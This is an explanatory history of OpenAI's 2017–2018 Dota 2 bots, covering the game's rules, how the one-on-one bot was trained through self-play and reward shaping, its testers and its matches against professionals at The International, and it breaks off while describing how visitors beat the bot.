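# OpenAI's Dota 2 bots and the people who played them, 2017 to 2018

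## What is Dota 2, and why did OpenAI train a program to play it?

Dota 2, released by the American company Valve in 2013, is a video game for two teams of five players. In 2017 and 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit research company in San Francisco, trained programs to play it and tested them against people ranging from its own staff to some of the best players in the world. The first program, the 1v1 bot, played a reduced version of the game with one player on each side, and beat leading professionals in August 2017. The second, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team. It beat amateurs and former professionals in the summer of 2018, lost to two teams of top professionals that August, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Both programs learned almost entirely by playing against copies of themselves.

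### How a game goes

The teams start in opposite corners of a square map, each in a base that contains a large building called the Ancient. The first team to destroy the other's Ancient wins. Each player controls one character, called a hero, which has health and a few abilities that no other hero has. A hero whose health runs out dies and returns at its base after a delay. The player loses time and gold, but a single death rarely decides the game.

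Three paths called lanes connect the two bases. At regular intervals, each base sends a small group of creeps down every lane. Creeps are weak, computer-controlled soldiers that walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. A beginner's guide from PC Invasion explains that the two sides' creeps fight each other to a standstill unless heroes intervene. Towers guard the lanes and shoot at enemies within range. The AI news site Synced counted 22 of them in its 2018 history of the project, *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*. Heroes mainly take towers by attacking them while creeps absorb the shots.

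Creeps are also the main source of income. When one dies, every enemy hero nearby gains experience, which unlocks and improves abilities, but only the hero that lands the killing blow (the "last hit") gets the gold. Players therefore time their attacks to get the last hit, and they kill their own dying creeps to deny them to the opponent. Gold buys items that make a hero stronger or give it new powers, and a courier carries them from the shop to the hero. Stronger heroes get kills more easily, so small early leads tend to grow.

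In the opening minutes the heroes usually split up, two to the top lane, one to the middle and two to the bottom. Later they gather to take towers or to ambush an opponent who has strayed too far forward. Heroes who group up give up gold they could have collected alone, and much of the strategy is judging when that is worth it. Teams must decide with limited information, because each sees only the area near its own units and buildings. A "fog of war" hides the rest of the map, though players can place wards, which reveal a small area. Neutral creatures live off the lanes, and either team may kill them for gold. The strongest, Roshan, drops an item that revives a dead hero once.

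Before the game starts, the teams take turns choosing their heroes in a draft. Synced counted 115 heroes in 2018. Some work well together and some are bad matchups for others, so a poor draft can put a team at a disadvantage from the start. The game itself lasts about 45 minutes on average.

### One against one

Tournaments occasionally hold one-on-one contests too. A Chinese event in March 2017 was the first in three years, according to GosuGamers' *DAC 2017 EnVy, Suma1L and RTZ eliminated in the first round* (2017). Both players used the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and fought only in the middle lane. The first to kill the opponent twice or destroy one tower won. The organisers banned neutral creatures, power-ups called runes, and several items, including two that help a hero recover health and mana (the energy that abilities use).

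OpenAI's 1v1 bot played under nearly the same rules. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* gives almost the same list of bans, but leaves out the Chinese event's rule that players may block creeps only with their own hero. It also adds a ten-minute limit, after which the player with more kills wins or, if kills are level, the player with more last hits and denies. The Chinese tournament seems to have had no such limit, since one of its matches was still going in the twentieth minute. Another ended soon after the fourth minute, when the professional SumaiL conceded after dying once.

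A match like SumaiL's shows how much depends on the first few exchanges. The earliest, called creep blocking, involves no fighting. Each player walks in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the two waves meet closer to that player's tower and the opponent has to come forward into danger. Kotaku's *An AI Is Beating Some Of The Best Dota Players* describes an arena crowd cheering when the bot did this well.

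The one-on-one format leaves out most of the full game. It has no draft and no teammates, uses one lane of three, and stops at the first tower, long before anyone threatens an Ancient. Kotaku likened it to a beginner at chess practising openings. Vice's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Bot Defeats Top Dota 2 Player at The International* called it "very, very far" from a real five-a-side game. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2017) guessed that one-on-one play mostly tests fine control of a character, which reinforcement learning could plausibly master, and that large-scale strategy would be the hard part. Irpan did not play Dota, but the rules support the guess.

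Still, tournament organisers had set the format's limits before OpenAI adopted it, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports no further simplification for the bot. The format also keeps some of the game's hidden information, since a player can step out of sight and the opponent must guess what comes next. OpenAI's announcement of the bot, *Dota 2* (2017), emphasises this, describing a game in which agents must learn to trick and deceive.

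### What makes the full game hard for a program

Programs had beaten the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and OpenAI explained the difficulty of Dota 2 by comparing it with those two games. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, or about 80,000 frames in an average game. OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game for each hero. In the June post that introduced the system, OpenAI (2018) compared this with 40 moves in chess and 150 in Go. On average, a hero had about 1,000 valid actions at any moment, compared with 35 in chess and 250 in Go.

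OpenAI's later technical paper, which first came out in 2019, has different figures for some of these quantities. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count as follows:

| Quantity | OpenAI, June 2018 | Berner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per game, Dota 2 | 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| Moves per game, chess and Go | 40 and 150 | 80 and 150 |
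| Actions to choose from, Dota 2 | about 1,000 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| Actions to choose from, chess and Go | 35 and 250 | 35 and 250 |
| Values describing the situation, Dota 2 | 20,000 | about 16,000 |
| Values describing the board, chess and Go | 70 and 400 | about 1,000 and 6,000 |

The chess figure probably doubled because a move by White and Black's reply count as one move in the first figure and two in the second. The count of 1,000 actions leaves out what OpenAI called the continuous parts, presumably including the exact spot at which a hero aims a spell, and that may explain much of the jump to 8,000 and more. The last two rows depend on how one represents a board, which makes input size the weakest of the comparisons. A Dota 2 program takes in 50 times as many values as a Go program by the first count and fewer than three times as many by the second, although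 Go's values are all yes-or-no and Dota's are mostly real numbers.

Most actions in Dota 2 amount to walking a few steps, while nearly every move in chess matters, as OpenAI itself pointed out, so a game with 20,000 decisions is not hundreds of times harder than one with 40. But the number of decisions does make it hard to assign credit for the result. If a team loses after 45 minutes, the mistake may lie anywhere in those thousands of small choices, and some plans take most of the game to produce results. OpenAI wrote that researchers, its own included, had generally believed that tasks this long would require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a long task into shorter ones. Training a program to play Dota 2 was a way to test that belief.

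Dota 2 players have to cope with hidden information, while chess and Go players can see the whole board. The rules of Dota 2 fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and practice takes far more computing time because the game needs milliseconds to compute one step, while a chess or Go engine needs nanoseconds. Valve also changed the game about once every two weeks, so a program could master one version and then have to play another.

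### Why this game

OpenAI wanted a hard game because it hoped that a system able to master one would be general enough to be useful outside games. Several games might have served, and OpenAI chose between them on practical grounds, according to Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, in Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). In November 2016 the team went down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a site where people watch others play. League of Legends came first, but it did not run on Linux, the usual operating system of the rented servers OpenAI would need for its practice games, and it gave programs no way to connect. Dota 2 was the first game on the list that had neither problem. It also had a community that analysed recordings of matches.

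In November, Brockman's team was thinking of connecting to the game through an interface for building modified versions of it, which they thought they could probably adapt. Valve happened to release an interface for bots in mid-December, shortly before OpenAI's work began in earnest. The new interface made the project easier, but it came too late to be the reason OpenAI chose Dota 2.

Dota 2's popularity meant that a program could meet opponents at every level of skill. Between 500,000 and a million people were playing at any given time, according to Berner and colleagues, and full-time professionals competed for prize money that OpenAI put at $40 million a year. Brockman valued the clarity of the test, saying "you know for sure that when you've done it, that you've done it." Publicity was surely part of the appeal too. DeepMind, a rival laboratory, had made its name in March 2016 when its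 program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Synced described victory over humans as a convincing way for researchers to make their mark.

### Learning by trial and error

OpenAI's first Dota program followed rules that an engineer wrote by hand. The programs that became famous used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which Berner and colleagues define as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. Given what the agent has seen so far, the policy might assign a probability of 70% to attacking, 20% to stepping back and 10% to standing still, and the agent then picks one action at random according to those probabilities. In these programs, the policy was a neural network,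 a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers.

An early OpenAI experiment from March 2017 is a small example. The agent played an archer, Drow Ranger, and had to kill Earthshaker, a hero that fights at close range and here followed fixed rules. Human players do this by kiting, which means shooting, backing out of reach, and shooting again. Suppose the agent earns +1 if Earthshaker dies and −1 if the archer does (the numbers are only for illustration). At first the agent acts at random, and in most games it stands too close and dies. In a few games it happens to step back between shots and survives. The learning algorithm (OpenAI Five used one called Proximal Policy Optimization) makes actions that led to better results more likely and other actions less likely. Over many games, the agent learns to kite without a programmer telling it how.

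The agent tries to maximise a weighted sum of present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more a distant reward counts relative to an immediate one. In a full game of Dota 2, the only reward that ultimately matters, winning, may be 20,000 steps away, so OpenAI added smaller rewards along the way for things like last hits and kills, a practice called reward shaping.

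The agent also needs an opponent, and in self-play it plays against current and past copies of itself. OpenAI argued in 2017 that a program that learns from examples can only be as good as the examples, whereas in self-play the practice material improves as the agent does. According to Kotaku, Brockman explained that the agent improves in small steps and needs opponents close to its own level, which a copy always is. A weakness of self-play is that the agent gets no practice against tricks its copies never try, and a human opponent may soon try one.

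### Two ratings

Dota 2 ranks human players by matchmaking rating, or MMR, which goes up with wins and down with losses. The game uses it to match people of similar strength. In August 2017, by OpenAI's figures, 15% of players were below 1,500 (players write 1.5k), 58% were below 3k and 99.99% were below 7.5k. In June 2018, OpenAI put 4k at about the 90th percentile and 5.5k at the 99th. MMR is a rougher guide to one-on-one skill than to overall skill. OpenAI described SumaiL as the top one-on-one player, although his MMR was 8.3k and that of Arteezy, whom it described as the top player overall, was 10k.

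OpenAI compared versions of its bots using a rating called TrueSkill. Like the Elo rating in chess, it is calculated from the results of games, which OpenAI ran automatically between versions. On the scale for OpenAI Five, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. If performance varies from game to game along a bell curve, as TrueSkill assumes, twice that lead would mean winning about 95%. The 1v1 bot was rated on a separate scale, so its ratings cannot be compared with those of OpenAI Five.

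OpenAI could use TrueSkill to see whether a new version beat the old ones, but not how that version would do against a person, because no people played in the games it was based on. Brockman recalled that shortly before the 1v1 bot played the professionals in August 2017, the team could see its TrueSkill going up but still "didn't really know" how good it was.

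## How did the one-on-one bot learn, and who tested it along the way?

Greg Brockman and Rafal Józefowicz started the project in late December 2016. Brockman worked on getting Dota 2 to run on rented servers, and Józefowicz wrote a bot by hand. Brockman recalled in Y Combinator's interview that Józefowicz had played three or four games of Dota but had watched more than 1,000 hours of other people playing.

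### The scripted bot

Józefowicz's bot followed rules, such as attacking a creep when one came into view, and took about three months to write. OpenAI wanted it partly as a benchmark, because the bots that come with the game are poor at one-on-one play. By writing it, the team also learned how Valve's bot interface, which any later bot would depend on, behaved in odd situations.

One way to test a one-on-one bot is to leave it alone in a lane and count its last hits. The scripted bot got 70 out of a possible 101 in ten minutes. OpenAI estimated about 97 for the learned bot of August 2017, extrapolating because that bot destroyed the tower before the ten minutes were up.

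The scripted bot did worse against people. OpenAI wrote that it lost to "reasonable humans". Berner and colleagues describe a scripted agent, possibly a later version for the full game, that could beat beginners but not amateurs. Synced reported that the early 2017 bot did beat amateurs, but that it improved only when someone supplied more expertise, and that scripting a bot to professional level was too complex for the researchers.

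Meanwhile, Brockman could not get the game to start on cloud servers, where it stopped with an obscure error message. The team noticed that his desktop computer gave the same message when its monitor was unplugged, so they configured the servers to simulate attached monitors. Brockman then translated the scripted bot from Lua, the language of Valve's interface, into Python, the language OpenAI preferred for machine learning. He also built a link that sent the state of the game to a Python program at every step and returned the program's chosen action. After that, most of the team could train agents without knowing how this setup worked.

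### An archer on an island

The first result from reinforcement learning came on 1 March 2017, in the kiting task with the archer and Earthshaker. According to Synced, the two heroes fought on a circular island under simplified rules. The agent learned to beat the scripted Earthshaker, but OpenAI said in June 2018 that the agent "got confused" when a person controlled the opponent. Jonathan Raiman, a researcher on the project, told Synced that people were good at avoiding the agent, mainly because they moved in ways that had not come up in training.

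For example, if the scripted Earthshaker always ran straight at the archer at the same speed, the agent could win by repeatedly shooting and walking back for a second, without learning to take account of the distance between the two heroes. That timing would no longer work against a person who circled or waited just out of range. The agent would never have met this situation, and nothing in its training would have favoured one response over another.

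To fix this, the team made the training games less regular. They randomized the units' health, speed and starting level, and according to Synced they also added glitches that occasionally stopped a hero from walking. They did this only in training. In test games the heroes had their normal properties, and the agent began to beat people.

It is a little surprising that these changes helped, since none of them made the training opponent behave more like a person. They probably helped because a fixed rhythm fails when Earthshaker may be faster or slower than last time. The agent does better if it responds to where the opponent is, and that habit also works against a human. Berner and colleagues give similar reasons for the randomisation in OpenAI Five. They write that an agent in a repetitive environment tends to get stuck on a mediocre strategy, and that it needs to have met many kinds of situation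 to cope with the many strategies people use.

The evidence from March 2017 is only a before-and-after comparison, and neither OpenAI nor Synced gives win rates for it. The agent may also have improved for other reasons. But the team later had a similar experience with the 1v1 bot. One test player had been beating it consistently and started to lose after the team increased the randomisation.

### From the island to the lane

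By the time Józefowicz thought he could not improve the scripted bot much more, the team had decided to try reinforcement learning on the same problem. Szymon Sidor, a research scientist on the project, went on holiday before this work began. When he came back, his colleague Jakub Pachocki had a learned bot that beat the scripted one. It had taken a week or two of engineering.

Sidor found the contrast with Józefowicz's three months striking. The comparison somewhat favors the learned bot, because Pachocki could build on the interface and the knowledge of the game from those three months. Still, the learned bot had become better than the scripted one without anyone telling it how to play. At some point in the spring or early summer (Brockman could not remember exactly when), the team made one-on-one play its goal for the year.

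Most of the work after that was engineering. Sidor estimated that the team spent a few person-weeks on what people would think of as machine-learning science. Bugs were a particular worry because many didn't crash anything and just made the bot learn a little worse, which could take a day of training to show up. The team looked for bugs mainly by reading the code, and sometimes gave up good programming style to keep it short. Brockman counted about ten people involved, though Berner and colleagues credit sixteen with developing the 1v1 training system.

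### What the bot observed, did and was rewarded for

Ten times a second, the 1v1 bot received a list of numbers from Valve's interface rather than an image of the screen. The list described the heroes, the creeps, the courier and the terrain near its own hero. The interface is meant to provide only what a human player could see, so an opponent who stepped out of sight disappeared from the list. Each list was about 3.3 kilobytes, less than a tenth the size of those OpenAI Five later received.

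People chose what went into the list, and they sometimes missed things. On 7 August, four days before the bot's public debut, the team realised it had never included whether the opponent was teleporting away, which any human can see. The form of the numbers mattered too. Przemysław Dębiak, a well-known competitive programmer who goes by Psyho, spent much of his time watching the bot play, looking for odd behaviour and tracing it back to how the team had represented some feature of the game. Brockman saw this kind of work as a way to keep the network's capacity for strategy instead of using it to read pixels.

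The bot chose actions such as moving to a spot, attacking a unit or using an item. It reacted in 67 milliseconds, but OpenAI reported that it took about as many actions per minute as an average human player.

OpenAI rewarded the bot for winning and also for kills, last hits and its hero's health. This reward shaping, described earlier, put some human knowledge of Dota into the training, because people had to decide that things like last hits were worth rewarding. Berner and colleagues write that the team set up the reward function once, at the start of the project, based on its members' familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. A later version of the bot, whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost, also learned to play, but far more slowly.

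When OpenAI unveiled the bot in August 2017, it disclosed almost none of this. Irpan, an outsider, guessed that the bot read the game through Valve's interface, had a shaped reward and learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). OpenAI confirmed the first two guesses within days but declined to discuss the bot's internals. The third was almost certainly right too, because in June 2018 OpenAI described OpenAI Five's training system, which used PPO, as a larger version of the one it had built for the 1v1 bot. According to Berner and colleagues, the team had considered several other algorithms early on, and PPO was the first to show any learning.

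### What the bot did not learn from self-play

The 1v1 bot learned most of what it did in a fight from self-play. OpenAI has written that it learned "entirely from self-play", but there were two exceptions.

Dota players follow builds, which are lists of items to buy in a certain order, and the team wrote a few dozen of these for the bot. The bot used these builds in training, and the team picked one of them for matches against people. The bot learned by itself how to use the items and how to fight an opponent who had them. It could not try a build that was not on the list, and since it trained against copies of itself, it never faced one either. In August, a professional beat it by using an unlisted build. OpenAI Five's builds and its rules for controlling the courier later came from the scripted bot, and the 1v1 bot's builds probably did too.

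The other exception was creep blocking, an opening manoeuvre that happens before the opponent comes into view. The team could therefore treat it as a separate single-player exercise, and they trained a model for it by reinforcement learning, with a special reward for blocking well.

An earlier attempt had started from recordings of expert matches, which OpenAI had been saving since November 2016 and which numbered 5.8 million by August 2017. In July 2017, Brockman began using them for behavioural cloning, which means training a network to predict what an expert would do in a given situation and then letting it act on the prediction. The clone learned to run to the middle lane. It also learned to zigzag as players do when they block creeps, but sometimes did so with no creeps behind it. Brockman concluded that cloning reproduces people's actions without their purpose.

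After about a month the clone blocked reliably, and Brockman handed it to Jie Tang, who improved it with reinforcement learning. In the November 2017 interview, Brockman called the result perhaps the best creep block anyone had seen. He writes in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* that Tang soon found a way to get better results without the cloning code, which left Brockman with nothing to show for his effort.

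On the day of the bot's debut, OpenAI said that the bot did not use imitation learning, but human recordings did contribute to the creep block for a while. If Tang had replaced the cloned version by 11 August, the statement was accurate for the bot that appeared on stage, but Brockman's essay does not date the change. Either way, imitation affected only the first seconds of the game.

The separate training may not have been necessary. Some time before June 2018, a member of the team went on holiday and left a model for two-against-two games training to see how much it would gain from the extra time. When he returned, the model had learned to block creeps without separate training or a reward for doing so.

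Creep blocking should be hard to learn by trial and error. A player has to make many small sidesteps in a row, a few wrong ones let the creeps past, and the benefit comes only later. Berner and colleagues note that the longer and more exact the sequence of actions leading to a reward, the less likely an agent is to explore it thoroughly. The two-against-two model evidently learned to do it with enough practice. This single case in a different format does not establish that the 1v1 bot would have done the same by August 2017, but it suggests that the special reward was a shortcut.

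### The computers

The final training system for the 1v1 bot used about 60,000 processor cores and 256 graphics processors (Nvidia K80s), all rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Copies of the bot played an estimated 300 years of Dota a day, or about 16 million games if each lasted ten minutes. A person who practised eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate a little over three years of play.

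The processor cores ran the games. At first this was impractical, because Dota 2 had to draw its graphics, which was very slow without a graphics processor. The team wrote software that intercepted the game's drawing commands and discarded nearly all of them, keeping only those the game needed to start. This left the graphics processors free for the neural network, which the system adjusted about 20 times a minute, each time using a batch of about 8.4 million observations.

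Pachocki and Sidor wrote the software that coordinated all this, called Rapid. According to *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, the common wisdom at OpenAI had been that reinforcement learning did not scale, meaning that adding more computers would not keep improving it. Pachocki and Sidor doubted this. They enlarged the system roughly every two weeks and never reached a point where doing so stopped helping. Brockman regarded this as the core breakthrough behind the Dota bots.

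The team tried new ideas each week and kept the TrueSkill rating of their best bot on a scoreboard on the wall. OpenAI said the gains came from new inputs, better algorithms and more computing, and that some came from letting the same experiment run longer. The rating rose in nearly a straight line over time, so the bot was improving on its earlier versions at a steady pace.

### The testers

To find out how the bot did against people, the team brought in testers of increasing skill. OpenAI identified the main ones only by MMR:

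| Date in 2017 | Tester's MMR | Share of players below that rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 1.5k | 15% | The tester says he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | 1.5k | 15% | The bot beats him |
| 30 June | 3k | 58% | The bot wins most games |
| 8 July | 7.5k | 99.99% | The bot barely gets its first win |

In May, two months after the kiting experiment, the bot still could not beat a tester who was one of the weaker players in the game, and he thought the gap was growing. A month later the bot could beat him, and once it did so regularly, he could no longer measure its progress. The 3k tester, slightly better than the typical player, took over that role for a time. OpenAI's own staff, who Brockman said were "not very good at Dota," stopped beating the bot at about the same stage. Sidor thought the last employee to win had done so a month or two before the August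 tournament.

The bot was winning most of its games against the 3k player. Eight days later it had beaten the 7.5k player, a semi-professional, only once, and a string of losses followed. The two results are therefore not directly comparable. Synced writes that the bot was beating professionals by July 2017, which is too early, since OpenAI's own timeline lists no win over a professional before 7 August.

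The semi-professional played hundreds of games against the bot over a couple of months, which makes his results hard to interpret. He was learning the bot's habits and picking up its tricks, so he was probably harder for the bot to beat in late July than a newcomer of the same rating. But the team was also adjusting the bot in response to its testers. Brockman described much of the job as seeing how people exploited the bot and making a small change to stop them. Fixing the weaknesses one tester found might still have left the bot open to someone else's tricks.

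The player whose wins prompted more randomisation exposed a weakness that the TrueSkill games had not. OpenAI does not give his rating, so it is unclear whether he was the semi-professional. The team could have trained the bot on his particular strategy, but they varied the training conditions more widely instead, which was more likely to also help against people the bot had not played.

Berner and colleagues thank eighteen playtesters: Samuel Anderson, Bowen Baker, Jordan Beeli, Alex Botev, Garrett Fisher, Austin Hamilton, James Timothy Herron, Pedja Marinkovic, Connor Mason, Devin McGarry, Joel Olazagasti, David Park, Ryan Perron, Alec Radford, William Rice, Jakob Roedel, Aaron Wasnich and Kieran Wasylyshyn. Radford and Baker worked at OpenAI. The list covers the whole project up to 2019 and gives no ratings or dates, so it is not enough to identify which of them, if any, were the 2017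 testers.

Games against people were also a bad way to plan the work. At first the team set targets such as beating a certain tester by a certain date. When the bot missed a target, nobody knew what they should have done differently, because progress depended on ideas that might not work. The team switched to listing the experiments they would try by the following week. Brockman said it was fair enough if they ran all of them and the bot did not improve.

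About two weeks before The International, the team decided there was little more it could do and put all its computers into one last, large experiment. At that point the bot could beat the semi-professional occasionally. It then started to beat him consistently, but the team did not trust the result because he had gone on holiday and was playing on a poor laptop. Brockman put the team's chances against the professionals at about even. Sam Altman, then OpenAI's co-chairman, remembered getting messages every night that swung between no chance and certain victory.

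## How did people fare against the one-on-one bot, and how did some beat it?

Most of the Dota team went to Seattle in August 2017 for The International, the yearly world championship, where Valve had arranged a show match on the main stage between the bot and one professional, Dendi. Many of the world's best players were in the building, so OpenAI used the days before the match to test the bot against as many of them as Valve could bring. The team worked behind a black cloth in a locker room in the basement of the stadium, KeyArena, and tried to keep quiet while the professionals played on the other side.

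### The scores

OpenAI published the results on 16 August. In this table the player's score comes first:

| Date in 2017 | Player | MMR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz, former professional | 6.2k | 0–3 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt, professional | 8.5k | 1–2 |
| 7 August | CC&C, professional | 8.9k | 0–3 |
| 9 August | Arteezy, professional | 10k | 0–10 |
| 10 August | SumaiL, professional | 8.3k | 0–6 |
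| 10 August | SumaiL, against the bot of 9 August | 8.3k | 2–1 |
| 11 August | Dendi, professional | 7.3k | 0–2 |

The players won 3 of the 30 games. In a Y Combinator interview three months later, Brockman remembered the score against SumaiL as 5–0 and thought Arteezy might have played 11 games, but the written timeline is closer to the events. The timeline leaves out Tuesday 8 August, when the bot played some lower-ranked commentators who Brockman thought did not push it to its limit.

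On the day of the Dendi match, OpenAI announced that the bot had been "undefeated against many top professionals" over the past week, and named SumaiL and Arteezy. No professional won a whole match against the newest version of the bot, so the claim is true in that sense, but Pajkatt did win a single game. SumaiL also won more games than he lost against the 9 August version, which OpenAI had already replaced by then. The announcement did not mention these losses, which came out five days later with the full timeline.

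The team changed the undefeated bot or trained it further between matches, so Blitz, Arteezy and Dendi each played a different version.

### Monday: a magic wand

Blitz (William Lee) played first and lost all three games. Pajkatt lost two and then won the third with an item the bot had never encountered so early in a game.

The item was a magic wand. It gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell nearby, and its owner can use all its charges at once to recover health and mana. Pajkatt saved up charges and baited the bot into attacking him, then healed himself with the wand and with faerie fires, cheap items that restore a little health immediately. The bot was usually very good at working out who would win a fight, but it had never used or faced an early wand because no build on the team's list included one. Brockman thought Pajkatt had sensed this gap and tested it to see what would happen.

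To fix this, the team added the wand build to the list so that the bot would learn through self-play what a wand could do. But training from scratch took about two weeks, and the show match was four days away.

The team therefore altered the existing run and kept what the network had learned. Brockman called this "surgery". The team added the new build and also the missing input about teleporting, which required changing the network itself. Sidor spent six hours updating the model. Two people reviewed every code change, because everyone was tired and a bug would have ruined the run with no time left for another. At about 3 a.m. they had to phone Microsoft's cloud service because they were exceeding the limit on the number of machines. Sidor stayed up for the last part only to keep Pachocki awake while he restarted the run. It was going again by 11 a.m. on Tuesday.

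### Wednesday: a bot that seemed broken

At 1 p.m. on Wednesday, Valve's representative told the team that Arteezy and SumaiL would arrive at four. Brockman asked whether they could come on Thursday instead, but their schedules were full. The team had their semi-professional tester play the latest version of the bot, and he said it was completely broken. The bot was losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps for no apparent benefit. The tester ran in to kill it to show how easy this was to punish, but he lost. According to Brockman, he lost five times before he worked out what to do.

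The bot had learned to bait opponents by taking damage early, which drew them into attacking, and then turning to fight at full strength. Nobody had specifically rewarded it for this. It presumably learned the trick because it worked on many of the copies it played against in training. Sidor thought the right response was to hold back and wait, since the bot had already put itself at a disadvantage, but a person who saw it playing so badly was tempted to go for the kill. He added that the bot only seemed to be playing with people's emotions.

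Baiting was still a bad strategy against a very strong player, and the team had three hours to deal with the problem. Jie Tang joined two versions so that Monday's bot played the first wave and the new bot took over afterwards. He finished 20 minutes before Arteezy was due. The others kept training the new bot, hoping that its copies would learn not to take the bait and that baiting would stop being worthwhile.

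Arteezy played the joined version first and lost three games. Nobody knew how the bot would behave at the switch, so Sidor stood beside him watching the timer, ready to distract him if the bot did something silly. Arteezy then played the new version, which had three extra hours of training, and lost to that as well. By then the bot had learned to counter the baiting. According to Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players*, Brockman told the audience on Friday that the bot had learned both to bait and to exploit others who baited.

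The bot could learn to counter baiting through self-play alone because its copies baited each other. Extra training alone could not have prepared it for Pajkatt's early wand, because the copies couldn't buy one until a person changed their item list.

### Thursday: SumaiL

Everyone who played the bot on Monday agreed that SumaiL would work out how to beat it. Arteezy and the coach he shared with SumaiL said the same on Wednesday. Scheduling problems delayed SumaiL's visit until Thursday, which left another day to improve the bot.

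The team updated the separate model for creep blocking that evening, which raised the bot's TrueSkill by one point. Further training added two more. Three points was a substantial gain for a single day, since OpenAI's later figures put a 1v1 bot of semi-professional level at about 70 and the best one at about 90.

SumaiL played the bot in a private lounge at KeyArena, according to Guinness World Records. He lost six games and called the bot unbeatable. He also noticed that it cast its razes, the main attacking spells of the hero they were both playing, from where he could not see it. OpenAI's team had not known why this was useful. A spell cast out of an enemy's sight does not add a charge to that enemy's wand. The bot probably picked up the habit after Monday night, when wands became a regular part of its training.

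SumaiL then beat Wednesday's bot 2–1. Sidor said that throughout the week, each day's bot was not good enough to beat the next day's professional, and that downloading the newest version of the network made the difference. SumaiL's results fit that account, but they are weak evidence for it. He played only three games against the older version, and the six he had just played against its successor may have helped him. Nobody tested the rest of the claim. Arteezy, for instance, never played Monday's bot on its own.

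Games between versions give a better idea of how quickly the bot was improving. Friday's bot won 60% of its games against Thursday's. If every day had brought the same gain, a bot would have won a little under 80% of games against its predecessor of three days before. That is a clear lead, but the older bot would still have won about one game in five. (Guinness World Records has the same version beating both SumaiL and Dendi. OpenAI's comparison of the two days' bots suggests otherwise.)

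### Friday: Dendi on the main stage

The earlier professionals had all played backstage. MCV's *OpenAI Dota 2 bot beats Dendi in showmatch at The International* describes Dendi (Danil Ishutin) coming on to the main stage on 11 August to thumping music, imitating a boxer. He had won the first International in 2011 and was a crowd favourite, but he was probably not the bot's hardest opponent that week. His rating of 7.3k was slightly below that of OpenAI's own tester, and this was the first International he had failed to qualify for.

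The bot and Dendi both played Shadow Fiend, as one-on-one rules usually require. This hero's attacks get stronger as it kills more units, so a player who misses last hits loses damage as well as gold, which makes the next last hit harder to get. The bot led from the start. Mineski's *TI7* (2017) describes it blocking its creeps perfectly until just short of the river, which crosses the middle of the map. It then got nearly every last hit and deny while trading blows with Dendi, and reached a higher level than him.

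The first game lasted about ten minutes. According to Business Insider's *Elon Musk's $1 billion AI startup made a surprise appearance*, Dendi said "Please, stop bullying me" during the match. SlashGear's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Bot Defeats World's Best Pro Player* reports that he gave up the second game after the bot killed him once. He declined to play a third, which would not have affected the result of a best-of-three match.

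Unlike SumaiL, who thought the bot was unbeatable, Dendi wrote in a tweet quoted by Entrepreneur that he was sure someone could beat it. But he said it left no room for even slight mistakes and that he would need many more tries. He thought the first few levels mattered most.

### The open event

The same day, OpenAI set up about 50 computers at The International and let visitors try to beat the bot by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games. Valve had 50 copies of a rare Shadow Fiend costume, called an Arcana, to give to winners.

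All 50 prizes were gone by the end of the night, according to htxt (2017), which quotes a tweet by the journalist Victoria Rose. Dot Esports adds that the winners were not professionals. Assuming one prize per win, visitors seem to have won at least 50 games, and possibly more, since they could have kept winning after the prizes ran out. OpenAI did not publish the number of wins, so the visitors' win rate cannot be calculated.

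Irpan (2019) writes that the visitors played an older version of the bot than the one that had beaten the professionals. If so, some of them may have had a slightly easier opponent than Dendi did. The difference probably does not explain their success, because OpenAI presented the winning tricks as weaknesses of the bot that SumaiL had called unbeatable, and did not say that the newest version lacked them.

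A more likely reason is that the visitors had far more attempts and a different aim. The professionals in the table played only 30 games between them, and a player who lost ten in a row, as Arteezy did, could still be good enough to win one game in ten. Sidor also thought professionals mainly wanted to use the bot to get better at the game and had little interest in odd strategies for beating it. The visitors wanted the prize, and they could watch what worked for others. When OpenAI later prepared to open its five-player system to the public, Irpan similarly predicted that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

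The Dota presenter SirActionSlacks tried to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, but the trick failed. OpenAI sorted the methods that worked into three kinds.

### Leading the creeps away

The first method won the game by destroying the tower, and the player hardly had to fight the bot at all. It went roughly like this:

1. The player walks deep into the bot's side of the map, to the stretch between its second and third towers, where its creeps appear.
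2. As a new wave appears, the player provokes the creeps into giving chase. They leave the lane and follow.
3. The player keeps running and picks up the next waves in the same way, until dozens of creeps are trailing behind.
4. The player's own creeps keep marching down the middle lane. With no enemy creeps to stop them, they reach the bot's tower and gradually wear it down.

According to htxt, a prizewinner who goes by menohaxor told other players that the general strategy was to take the first tower. This method fits that description.

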